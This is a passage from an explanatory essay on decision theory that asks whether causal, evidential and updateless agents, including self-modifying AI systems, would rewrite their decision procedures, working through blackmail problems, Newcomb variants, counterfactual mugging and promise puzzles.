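The first row is better for the system, but a causal agent ends up in the second. Let *b* be the agent's probability that the researcher will release the virus. The researcher's decision depends on the original code, which the agent can no longer change, so *b* is the same whatever the agent installs now. If the agent remains willing to pay, it expects to lose $100 million × *b*. If it installs a refusal, it expects to lose $150 million × *b*, because the virus would do its damage if released. Refusing is worse for any *b* above zero, so the agent remains willing to pay. The researcher can work this out from the original code, and so releases the virus.

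Letting the agent rewrite itself earlier, before the researcher has obtained the code, doesn't help, because the researcher will still get the original version and the agent can't change that version. Soares and Fallenstein therefore conclude that an agent pays the blackmailer whether it uses CDT or any procedure a causal agent would install. The people who write the original code could prevent the blackmail by writing a different program, but the agent can only rewrite itself after the original code exists.

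In ordinary blackmail, by contrast, the researcher is about to steal whatever code the agent has. A causal agent that can rewrite itself first will install a program that refuses to pay, and will even give something up for the chance to do so. The researcher then reads the new program and doesn't blackmail the agent.

A causal agent facing Retro Blackmail might pay to stay vulnerable. Suppose someone offers it a patch that would make it refuse all such demands, and will apply the patch unless the agent pays to prevent this. The agent is certain that the copy of itself in the researcher's simulation avoids the patch. It therefore expects the virus whether or not it is patched, with a loss of $150 million if it is and $100 million if it isn't. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to avoid the patch, which brings its total loss to $149 million. It would pay less if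 it were less sure about the copy. For example, if it thought the probability that the copy avoids the patch was one half, it would pay at most $25 million.

Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should instead reason that the instance the researcher studies is considering the same modification on the same grounds, and so will reach the same conclusion. An agent that took this into account would accept the patch and never receive the threat. A causal theorist can answer that the researcher already has the code, and that the agent can't change this by committing now to lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Their disagreement is the same as the one about editing a copied player, but the stakes are higher and the other party exploits the agent deliberately.

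The result also depends on the researcher ignoring the agent's current program. Suppose, as an addition to Soares and Fallenstein's case, that the researcher has a probability *r* of inspecting that program before acting, and gives up if it finds a refusal there. An agent that installs a refusal now loses $150 million × (1 − *r*) in expectation, while an agent that pays loses $100 million. Refusing is better if *r* is above one third. A causal agent therefore has good reason to get blackmailers to inspect its current program, if it can.

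### What the successor would count

Arbital sums up Son-of-CDT as reasoning like FDT about correlations formed after the switch and like CDT about earlier ones. Some defenders of FDT use the example of a voter to show how odd this mixture would be. A group of like-minded friends could swing an election if enough of them voted, and each expects the others to decide much as they do. One of them adopted Son-of-CDT when she turned 20. She takes account of the resemblance that developed the following summer, when the friends spent a lot of time together and came to think alike about voting. She ignores any resemblance from the summer before, from a childhood with the same teachers, or from belonging to the same species, even though her birthday has nothing to do with elections.

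Critics of this view doubt that she would take any of these resemblances into account. When she chose her new procedure, she changed only herself. If her friends' votes don't depend on which procedure she chose, then choosing one that leads her to vote could not have led any more of them to vote.

The critics are right about many cases, because how a correlation arose matters more than when. Suppose that her friends learned over the summer how she makes decisions, and that they will vote only if they expect her to. Her procedure is then one of the causes of their votes, so a causal agent choosing a procedure at 20 would have reason to choose one that leads her to vote. Suppose instead that she and her friends all read the same persuasive book that summer. The book made them alike, and her friends would have voted or stayed at home whatever procedure she had chosen. Son-of-CDT ignores this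 resemblance even though it formed after the switch.

The shorter Arbital entry is more accurate. It says that the successor acts as if it controls only things that are both correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation. These include a copy made after the switch, because the copy inherits the program that the agent installed, but not a stranger who happens to think like the agent.

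Many cases will fall in between. Suppose the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma runs the installed program with probability *r*, and otherwise makes a move that the switch could not have affected. Cooperating gains 1 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so the successor cooperates only if *r* is above one half. In Newcomb's problem the threshold is much lower, so a predictor that combined a scan from 6 a.m. with even a little information from 8 a.m. could get the successor to take one box.

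The description of Son-of-CDT as FDT with a starting date also assumes that other parties care only about what an agent would do, not how it decides. In an example from Arbital, a being called Upsilon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for agents that choose between "one-boxing" and "two-boxing" by picking whichever comes first alphabetically. A causal agent that expected Upsilon to examine its new program would install alphabetical choice, at least for that decision. An FDT agent that took one box for its usual reasons would get nothing.

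Arbital treats Upsilon's game as an unfair test of a decision theory, like a game in which someone hits causal agents with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. When Sjölander compares theories in Newcomb's problem, he excludes such cases by assuming that if two theories dictate the same act, the predictor is equally likely to expect two-boxing under either. He adds that this could fail in principle, for instance if followers of one theory were harder for the predictor to read. These restrictions are sensible for judging theories, but an agent picking its own successor has no reason to adopt them. If it expects to meet Upsilon, or a predictor that some procedures can fool, it will take that into account when choosing.

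So Son-of-CDT isn't one particular procedure. Two causal agents with the same goals would install different programs if they expected to meet different predictors. The best program could sometimes be plain FDT. A program with a cut-off date may take more work to write, and an agent that expected to meet few predictors with old information might save more by leaving the cut-off out than it would lose through unnecessary one-boxing. But the agent would never give something up in order to influence a prediction that it believes was made too early for the switch to affect.

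### If the agent might be the simulation

All of this assumes that the agent knows it is the real agent, not a simulation. Neal's defence of one-boxing against near-perfect predictors rests on the agent doubting this. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that any predictor that simulates people has to leave them unsure whether they are simulated, because a simulation that knew what it was would be a poor guide to the real person's behaviour. He says this uncertainty makes decision theories' reasoning "more updateless", since the agent no longer knows which position it occupies.

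Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* whether the same move can work for Newcomb-like problems in general. In one of their examples, a predictor that is right only 75% of the time flips a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with 50% probability, and on tails, it simulates the player and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. Someone choosing a policy in advance would expect $750,000 from one-boxing and $251,000 from two-boxing.

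A causal agent facing the boxes has to decide how likely it is to be the simulation, and philosophers disagree about how to do this. One method gives equal weight to three possible situations: real after heads, real after tails, and simulated after tails. The chance of being simulated is then one third. Another method gives heads and tails one half each, then divides the tails half equally between the real player and the simulation, which makes the chance one quarter. With these prizes, one-boxing comes out ahead on both methods, by about $333,000 on the first and about $249,000 on the second. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out that even a small chance of being in a simulation can be enough to favor one-boxing when it might multiply the final payoff by a thousand. The break-even chance here is 1 in 1,001.

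The same reasoning applies to Retro Blackmail. Suppose the researcher makes the prediction by running the original code, and the agent deciding whether to accept the patch thinks it may be that run. The agent cares only about the real system's money and expects its other instance to turn the patch down. If it is the simulation, accepting the patch stops the virus and saves the real system $100 million. If it is the real system, accepting costs $50 million, because the virus comes anyway. Accepting is better if the chance of being the simulation is above one third. At even odds the agent expects to gain $25 million by accepting, so a causal agent in this position accepts the patch without giving up CDT.

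Cooper and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for problems in which the behaviour of the predictor, or of another player, varies smoothly with the probability that the agent will choose each option. In all such problems, there is a way of assigning beliefs about who one is that lets a CDT agent accept the policy that looked best in advance. But the agent may also accept other policies.

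Their example of the twins Dorothea and Theodora can be used to show this. They play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, wakes twice and chooses each time. She counts as cooperating only if she does so on both occasions. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each awakening with probability

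1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as though there were six simulations and one real Dorothea, and put her chance of being the real one at 1/7. By these figures, her best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which gives her about 2.19 on average. But if she expects to defect every time, she has no reason to change, because even if she is a simulation, the other two will defect and outvote her. Always defecting gives her about 2.08 on average. CDT with these beliefs accepts both policies, and which one Dorothea follows may depend on what she initially expects of herself.

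The reply also depends on Neal's condition that the simulated agent wants what the real one wants. Suppose an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy thinks its choice is equally likely to determine the first player's move or the second's, and cares only about the first player's payoff. Cooperating lowers that payoff by 1 in the first case and raises it by 2 in the second, for an expected gain of 0.5. But in the usual version of the dilemma, each player cares about its own payoff. Cooperating then lowers the agent's payoff by 1 whichever player it is, so uncertainty about its identity gives it no reason to cooperate.

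The reply also doesn't help an agent that can see which player it is. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who wear differently coloured shoes. A twin who looks down knows that she is not the other one, even though their choices may be as strongly correlated as before. They get around this by letting an agent give some probability to being anything that acts as it does, whatever that thing observes and whether or not the predictor runs a real simulation. This widens the result a great deal, but the twin must then give some probability to being someone she can see she is not. It also brings CDT much closer to FDT. Some difference remains, since an FDT agent treats its decision as settling both its own act and the prediction, while an agent that might be a simulation thinks it is settling one or the other.

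Even with beliefs this flexible, the reply does not work for every problem. Cooper and colleagues prove that when behaviour can change abruptly in response to a tiny change in the agent's policy, there is at least one problem in which CDT cannot accept the best policy under any reasonable beliefs of this kind. They require reasonable beliefs to give some probability to being an exact copy whenever one might exist, and none to being in a situation that could not occur.

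Many predictors that matter in practice don't simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues describe one that makes its forecast from a person's DNA at birth. A causal agent who has no doubt that she isn't being simulated takes both boxes against this predictor, and nobody who is already alive has a causal reason to commit to one-boxing. A person would have such a reason only if they could somehow choose their own genes before birth. The voter who shares a species and a childhood with her friends is in much the same position. She has no reason to think that she is a simulation inside one of their heads, so her successor still ignores what she and her friends have in common.

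## Whether evidential and updateless agents keep their procedures

An evidential agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its copy, regardless of when the predictor made its forecast or the copy was made, so it has no reason to rewrite itself for either problem. In other problems, it learns something before it chooses and can foresee that it will respond to the information in a way it now considers a mistake, which gives it a reason to switch procedures. An updateless agent doesn't have this reason, because it keeps to the policy that looked best before it learned anything. Its choices therefore depend heavily on what it believed at the start.

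### When a rule recommends itself

Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision method for a whole sequence of problems is itself a decision problem. One can therefore apply any decision rule to the question of which rule to use, and it may favour a rival. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, used this idea to define when a rule is self-recommending. A "comprehensive strategy" specifies an act for every decision problem an agent could face, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current beliefs, values and options. A rule is self-recommending for given starting beliefs and values if the strategies that describe its follower's behaviour are among those the rule ranks highest.

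No sensible rule passes this test from every starting point. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will forget this before she can bet on it, would do better with a rule that always bets on heads. Someone who now cares about others' happiness, but expects to care only about money later, would rather her later self not act on its own values. Meacham also describes an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking, but expects to drink if she goes. Under EDT, she should stay at home, even though the strategy of going and not drinking ranks higher.

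Meacham therefore applies the test only to agents who expect to condition on what they learn and keep their present values, and who are almost certain they will follow the rule, so forgetfulness, changing values and weakness of will can't explain a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. Otherwise, they say, people might have to hide decision theory textbooks from their loved ones, who could adopt the correct theory and do worse.

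### Three problems in which an evidential agent would switch

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An evidential agent takes both boxes whether or not it sees the million, because its choice would tell it nothing new about the contents. A good predictor foresees this, so evidential agents usually find only $1,000, while players who would take one box whatever they saw usually find $1,000,000. An evidential agent that hasn't looked yet therefore rates a policy of taking one box far above its own.

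When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many one-boxers agreed after some discussion that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes. They were arguing from the advantages of being committed to taking one box, and few were following EDT.

Meacham takes another example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games of baseball, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose that bet. If the agent hears that it will win, EDT recommends the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more. If it hears that it will lose, EDT again recommends the Red Sox, because a losing bet on them costs less. The agent bets on the weaker team every time, and over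 the series it can expect

Red Sox every time: 1 × $2 − 9 × $1 = −$7

Yankees every time: 9 × $1 − 1 × $2 = $7

A causal agent bets on the Yankees because its bet doesn't affect the game. This assumes that it still gives the Yankees a 90% chance after hearing the announcement, which is reasonable if it had thought itself equally likely to place either bet. Before the predictor's announcement, the evidential agent agrees that betting on the Yankees is the better policy.

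In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem, an AI system that trades on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher asks the system for $100 million if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and the system would refuse. Otherwise the researcher sends nothing. The message explains all this but doesn't reveal whether there is a scandal.

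An evidential agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying doesn't affect whether the scandal happened. The table shows the losses from each policy before any message arrives.

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
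| Pay if asked | message arrives, loses $100 million | no message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if asked | no message, loses nothing | message arrives, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

An evidential agent that considered this in advance would give up as much as $99.6 million to become an agent that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein designed the case to get around a defence by the philosopher Ellery Eells, who argued that an agent with enough self-knowledge usually would not choose an act merely because it is good news.

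An EDT system may also avoid paying if the researcher predicts its behaviour by simulating it. As Treutlein argued, the system then can't tell whether it is the real trader or the simulation. Suppose it gives both possibilities equal weight in each world where they exist. If it refuses, it should then put the chance of a scandal at about 0.8%, because the simulated system gets the message whether or not there is a scandal. Its expected loss is about $1.2 million from refusing and about $100.1 million from paying, so it refuses. This argument doesn't apply if the researcher predicts the system's behaviour by some other method.

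Information harms the evidential agent in two ways in these cases. Seeing inside the boxes removes a correlation that would have led it to the profitable choice, while the predictor's announcement and the researcher's message create correlations that lead it to a costly one. In all of these cases, the agent would do better to settle on a policy before receiving the information.

### Satan's Apple and the Binding Principle

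CDT can also fail Meacham's test, even without a predictor. In an example from Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004), Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. The first piece is half the apple, the next is a quarter, and so on. He makes each offer in half the time of the one before, so he finishes within two minutes. Eating a piece is worth its size to Eve, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units.

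Each piece is worth taking on its own, because taking it can't change whether Eve accepts infinitely many pieces, which is what would harm her. A causal agent therefore takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. It would have got almost 1 by stopping after a hundred pieces, and 0 by refusing them all. An evidential agent also takes every piece if it regards its choices about different pieces as independent.

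Nobody will ever receive infinitely many offers, but Meacham also discusses a finite problem that causes trouble for CDT. Death's appointment book lists the city, Damascus or Aleppo, where a man is reliably predicted to be tomorrow. The man dies if he goes to that city. In a version by Reed Richter, he starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert at nightfall, five hours from now. As a causal agent walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death expects him there, so he turns around. He wavers for about four hours and then heads for the nearer city. He can foresee all of this, and would rather have spent the time in a tavern.

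Binding would solve all these problems. Eve could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, and the man could bind himself to walk to Aleppo. An evidential agent could bind itself to take one transparent box, bet on the Yankees or refuse the researcher. Meacham represents binding as extra options that let an agent choose any strategy and go directly to the outcome that strategy would have produced. Willpower isn't enough, because an agent that always carries out its plans but makes each choice by EDT or CDT behaves as it would have anyway.

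Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that there is nothing wrong with the standard theories, and that agents that can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations. Meacham calls the idea behind this the Binding Principle: if a theory gives a counterintuitive result only for agents that can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. If the principle is correct, EDT and CDT are both self-recommending in the sense that matters, since an agent that follows either theory and can bind itself will adopt a strategy that the theory ranks as highly as any other.

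Meacham rejects the principle. He argues that an agent that can bind itself faces a different decision problem, with more options, and that doing well in that problem doesn't justify how a theory handles the original one. He compares the principle to defending CDT in the Damascus case by saying that the man would be fine if he could toss a coin that Death couldn't predict. He says that knowing everything would also be useful, but we can't ignore a theory's bad results for agents who don't know everything.

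He does accept a weaker principle: if *no* rule could avoid a bad result without binding, then the result is not a fault of any particular rule. But other rules can avoid these results. Meacham's own example is "cohesive decision theory", which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do at the start. In its evidential form, it scores a comprehensive strategy σ by

CoEU(σ) = Σ P₀(*w* | σ) × U₀(*w*)

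Here *w* is a possible world, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and values. The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and does what it prescribes for the present situation. The agent needs no earlier promise or special willpower. If no strategy scores highest, as with the apple, the theory allows any that comes close enough, so Eve may stop after a hundred pieces.

Cohesive decision theory is an updateless procedure, and Soares and Fallenstein note its similarity to the updateless decision theory (UDT) that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Meacham doesn't claim it is free of problems. An agent who follows its evidential form takes only one box even when she can see the money in both. The alcoholic who follows it goes to the bar, because it ranks going and staying sober highest and ignores how likely she is to drink.

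### Whether failing the test is a fault

A defender of CDT can also deny that a rule ought to recommend itself in this sense. Schwarz (2021) does so in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, responding to a two-stage game by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In the first stage, the agent plays Newcomb's problem with an empty transparent box and an opaque box that contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. In the second, before anyone opens the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

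| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet on "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, then bet on "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, then bet on "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, then bet on "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

By the second stage, the agent is almost certain that the prediction was right, so it bets on "right". Whether it took one box or both, making the other choice and betting on "wrong" would have earned it $50 more, whatever the predictor expected. So either way, a causal agent follows a plan that is worse, by causal standards, than another it could have followed.

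Schwarz doesn't think this shows that the agent has chosen badly. At each stage the agent controls only its present choice, and it should treat its other choices like those of another person. Two players who both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought this about alone. Comparing whole plans wrongly assumes that the agent controls all its choices at once.

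Schwarz's reply works well for an agent that can't influence its later choices. But an agent that can rewrite itself can influence them, so it has no reason to keep a procedure if it expects the resulting choices to be bad by its present standards.

### What an evidential agent would install

When a causal agent chooses a new decision procedure, it considers only what the switch can still affect, so its successor ignores predictions made too early for the switch to influence. An evidential agent considers what the switch is evidence of, which can include events that happened long before it.

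In Meacham's example, a predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. As with the forecast from DNA, a causal agent takes both boxes even if it can bind itself. An evidential agent that hasn't yet seen inside the transparent boxes binds itself to take one, because its commitment is evidence that the million is there, even though it doesn't cause it to be there. In Retro Blackmail, an evidential agent would also accept the patch if it didn't yet know whether the researcher had released the virus, because accepting would be strong evidence that the researcher had predicted a refusal. A causal agent would pay to avoid the same patch.

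| When the agent can rewrite itself | Causal agent's successor | Evidential agent's successor |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, before a prediction that depends on the agent's procedure | one box | one box |
| Transparent boxes, after the prediction but before seeing inside | both boxes | one box |
| Transparent boxes, after seeing inside | both boxes | both boxes |
| Baseball bets, before any announcement | bets on the Yankees | bets on the Yankees |
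| Evidential Blackmail, before any message | refuses | refuses |

This difference matters for the old taunt that if causal agents are so clever, they ought to be rich. Causal theorists have replied that evidential agents also end up poorer in some cases, such as the transparent boxes and the baseball bets. Meacham points out that the Binding Principle would undermine this reply, since an evidential agent that can bind itself does well in both cases. A causal agent would still lose to a predictor that acted before the agent was born.

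An evidential agent is still limited by what it knows when it switches procedures. Meacham considers an agent that knows from the start what is in both boxes. It takes both and gets only $1,000, but it never expected one-boxing to make it rich, so it never had a reason to bind itself to one-boxing.

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that an evidential agent often wouldn't install updateless EDT. In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a single game for them, in which each program can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy a program that never pays or an updateless evidential program. If she and Bob both deploy updateless programs, the two programs will almost certainly make the same move. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy one. Neither side can observe or predict the other, and Alice believes that her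 choice of program is not evidence of Bob's choice or of what his program will do.

Once deployed, Alice's updateless program would pay, because it would treat its own payment as evidence that a similar program of Bob's was paying too. It would estimate the value of paying at 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. But when Alice chooses which program to deploy, she reasons that if Bob has deployed an updateless program, it will pay regardless of her choice. She then expects $4 if her program pays and $5 if it doesn't, so she deploys the program that never pays.

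Finnveden concludes that an evidential agent's successor will cooperate based on its *parent's* correlations rather than its own. If Alice's choice of program had been good evidence about Bob's, she would have had reason to choose one that helped him. The successor will also keep looking for evidence about which other agents the parent was correlated with when it made the switch, as long as the evidence is easy enough to get and could change whom the successor should help.

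The voter who adopted Son-of-CDT at 20 ignored what she and her friends shared from childhood. If she had been an evidential agent, her successor could have taken it into account, because her decision to switch might have been evidence about her friends' decisions. The successor would still ignore a friend who came to think like it only later, unless her switch had also been evidence about that friend.

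### Why an updateless agent would stay as it is

Let *V*(σ) be the expected utility of a policy σ according to an updateless agent's prior, the beliefs it had before making any observations. The agent follows a policy σ* for which

*V*(σ*) ≥ *V*(σ) for every policy σ it could follow

Any program an updateless agent might install would carry out some policy, and that policy can't rank above σ* under the agent's prior. The agent might install a program that runs faster, but it doesn't expect any program to choose better. Later observations don't change this, because the agent always compares policies by the same prior. It already one-boxes with transparent boxes, bets on the Yankees and refuses the researcher, so it doesn't need to bind itself to do any of these.

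Like the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, this argument assumes that the world doesn't respond to how an agent decides. Upsilon, who rewards agents for choosing alphabetically, would give an updateless agent a reason to switch procedures too.

The argument is also less secure than it looks. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, calls it a conjecture that an updateless agent would keep its procedure, and says he knows of no theorem showing this. Finnveden thinks the conjecture is probably false, for the same reason that Alice doesn't deploy the updateless program. An updateless agent's later decision might be correlated with things that its present decision about what to install is not correlated with. From its present point of view, letting its later self act on those correlations would then be a mistake, even though both selves have the same prior.

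Demski answers that any such theorem must rest on assumptions. This one would need to assume that a later act has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces the agent to perform it. Finnveden agrees that this assumption would defeat his counterexample, but he doubts that it holds in practice. He compares a person deciding whether to program an AI to take some action with the resulting superintelligence deciding whether to take it a thousand years later, using a computer the size of Jupiter. He expects the person's decision to correlate mostly with those of humans and other evolved species, and the AI's mostly with those of other superintelligences.

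### What the agent gives up

Counterfactual mugging is the standard illustration of the price an updateless agent pays. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Once the coin lands heads, paying gains the agent nothing, so an evidential or causal agent that has updated on the result refuses. Before the toss, both would have bound themselves to pay if they could, though the causal agent would have done so only if binding itself would influence the prediction. An updateless agent pays even without having bound itself. It knows it will never get the $100 back, but it follows a policy that would have done well if the coin had landed tails. In William MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent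 that follows such a policy dies.

Whether the payment is a mistake partly depends on what the agent wants. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai includes "indexical" values, which depend on who or where the agent is, among the open problems that his own line of work has raised. Such values can leave an agent dissatisfied with its own later preferences, and UDT avoids this problem only by assuming that agents don't have them. For example, the selfish player who is copied in the Prisoner's Dilemma has reason to care about what happens in both rooms before the copying, but afterwards cares only about the room it is in. It wants its own payoff throughout, so in one sense it meets Meacham's condition that an agent's values stay the same, but it no longer wants the same outcome.

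Some writers also doubt that the case against updating is as strong as many people think. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* questions how confidently people claim that an evidential agent that updates "doesn't work".

A poor prior can cost an updateless agent much more than $100. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference entry that Demski edited in May 2026, says that UDT works well in well-defined problems to which the prior gives high probability, but that "in some senses" it "does not learn". An updateless agent does still react to evidence, since, as Meacham points out, a comprehensive strategy can prescribe different acts for different current beliefs. But evidence never changes the weights the agent gives to different possible worlds when it chooses the strategy.

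Demski's "lizard worlds", in which lizards reward agents that follow the policies of an agent that updates, show how this can go wrong. Suppose an agent's prior gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a world in which lizards pay $10 million to any agent that would refuse counterfactual muggings everywhere else. Refusing is then worth $10,000 by the prior, while paying is worth about $4,950, so the updateless agent refuses. It goes on refusing even after it has seen overwhelming evidence that it doesn't live in the lizard world, whereas an agent that updates would then stop considering the lizards.

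A commenter objected that other theories have the same problem, since an agent that updates might give up apples for life if its prior led it to expect that God would reward it for this after death. The commenter argued that a reasonable prior should solve both problems by giving such hypotheses very low probabilities. Demski agrees that strange hypotheses can mislead any agent, but he thinks UDT is significantly worse off because it is also vulnerable to lizard worlds, which are harder to deal with.

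Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, asks how far back an updateless agent should go to find its prior. Some proponents think it should keep commitments it would have made before it existed, in case someone studied its design before deciding whether to build it. At that point it would have known only what pure reason can establish about the universe. Wyeth thinks this would greatly magnify any fault in the prior, and he says he would not build a robot that way.

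The problem gets worse if the agent is also updateless about mathematics. Someone could replace the coin in the mugging with a distant digit of pi, paying out if the digit is odd and asking for money if it is even. An agent that initially gave each possibility a probability of one half would still pay after calculating that the digit is even. Wyeth worries that an agent might follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

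Wyeth suggests the evidential agent's successor as an alternative. The successor makes its commitments using everything its parent knows when it switches, so it should succeed in the Newcomb-like problems the parent anticipated. But if the parent is free to rewrite itself as soon as it is created, it may do so while it still knows almost nothing, and the successor will have many of the same problems. An agent might need to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to rewrite itself, which would at least delay the switch until it knew more.

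Others have looked for a compromise between learning and being updateless. Vanessa Kosoy, in a reply to Demski, says that no agent can both learn and stay perfectly faithful to its prior. She suggests that agents rely on their priors about physics but learn about logic. Such an agent would pay after an ordinary coin toss but could refuse once it had calculated the digit of pi. Demski suggests that an agent facing the same mugging repeatedly might pay only a limited number of times, or a certain fraction of the time, and so gain something from being updateless without losing too much in any one world. A critic replied that this doesn't remove the conflict, because for each offer the agent must still choose between acting on what it has learned and keeping the policy that looked best before.

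### Possibilities the agent had not considered

An agent might also encounter a possibility that its prior left out. Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish two responses in *Open-minded updatelessness*. A "closed-minded" agent keeps to its original policy. An "open-minded" agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of the new possibility, and follows the policy that is best under this revised prior. It doesn't update on the event that made it think of the possibility.

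Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or "dare" (drive on). Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her perfectly. He dares if he expects her to swerve in response, and swerves if he expects her to dare. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. She therefore adopts a policy of always daring, expecting him to swerve.

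Suppose he dares anyway. Alice now realises that he might be a reckless driver who dares no matter what she does. Let *p* be the prior probability she thinks she should have given to this. Her options are worth

Always drive on: −10*p*

Swerve if he dares: −1

If *p* is above one tenth, an open-minded Alice swerves. A closed-minded Alice drives on, and crashes if he is reckless.

But an ordinary predictor can take advantage of an open-minded Alice. He foresees that if he dares, she will think of the reckless driver and swerve, so he dares. She gets −1, when a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always both follow the policy that is best according to its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer the open-minded agent that follows its revised prior, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

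An open-minded updateless agent may therefore have reasons to switch. Macé and colleagues think it would want to become closed-minded only under certain conditions. Staying open-minded might take too much computation, or the agent might fear that it will come to hold beliefs or preferences it now rejects. Other agents might also treat it differently if it were closed-minded, for instance because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment. In that case it could gain by becoming closed-minded early, while it still knows little about the agents it will meet.

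## Whether a reason to adopt a procedure is a reason to act on it

On Friday, the woman who switched on Monday takes only the opaque box. The million is almost certainly in it, and nothing she does now can remove it. Taking the transparent box as well would get her another $1,000. A causal agent can agree that she was right to switch on Monday and still think she is making a mistake on Friday. Some philosophers deny that both can be true, because they think it is rational to act on any way of deciding that is worth adopting. Others reply that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. One can also argue that CDT, applied to the right causal model, recommended taking one box all along.

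### A stranded driver and a glass of toxin

Ordinary promises raise the same question as Newcomb's problem. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a driver whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver is a stranger, who would take him home for a large reward, but the stranded driver can't pay until they get there. He never does anything he believes will be worse for himself, and he can't lie convincingly. He knows that he wouldn't pay once he was home, because paying would then only cost him money. The stranger can tell, and leaves him in the desert overnight. Later writers call the case Parfit's hitchhiker and often make the traveller's life depend on the ride.

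Parfit argues that the driver cannot simply decide to pay, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The driver first has to become a different sort of person.

In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, nobody gains anything if the player carries out her intention, whereas the stranger in the desert wants to get paid. In David Gauthier's version, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), a wealthy scholar will put $1 million in the player's bank account at midnight if he believes that she sincerely intends to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at judging intentions, and nothing she does in the morning affects the money. By then she will have no reason to drink, and she can see this the night before, so it is unclear how she could form the intention.

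### Judging methods of deliberation

Gauthier's main example is a pair of farmers. One has crops that will be ready next week, and the other's will be ready a week later. Both do better if they help each other harvest. But the first farmer is selling his farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by returning the help. If he judges each act by its consequences, he won't return it. His neighbour can predict this and doesn't help him, so each harvests alone.

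Gauthier thinks the farmer goes wrong by judging acts one at a time. He proposes judging methods of deliberation instead. A method is rational if and only if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, and an act is rational if a rational method supports it. The effects of using a method include the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it selects. A farmer whose method leads him to return help can sincerely promise to do so, and so gets the help. When he later spends a day in his neighbour's field for no further benefit, he acts rationally.

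Someone could accept that the farmer should adopt this method and still call the day in the field a mistake. Gauthier says that such an objector treats action like belief. A belief is true or false whatever method led to it, so believing something false can sometimes be useful. The objector supposes that an act, too, is either the best available at the time or not, and that having a method that selects worse acts can be useful. Gauthier denies that acts have a standard independent of the method that selects them. He argues that an account on which rational deliberation defeats its own purpose is worse than one on which it doesn't, though he doesn't accuse the objector of inconsistency.

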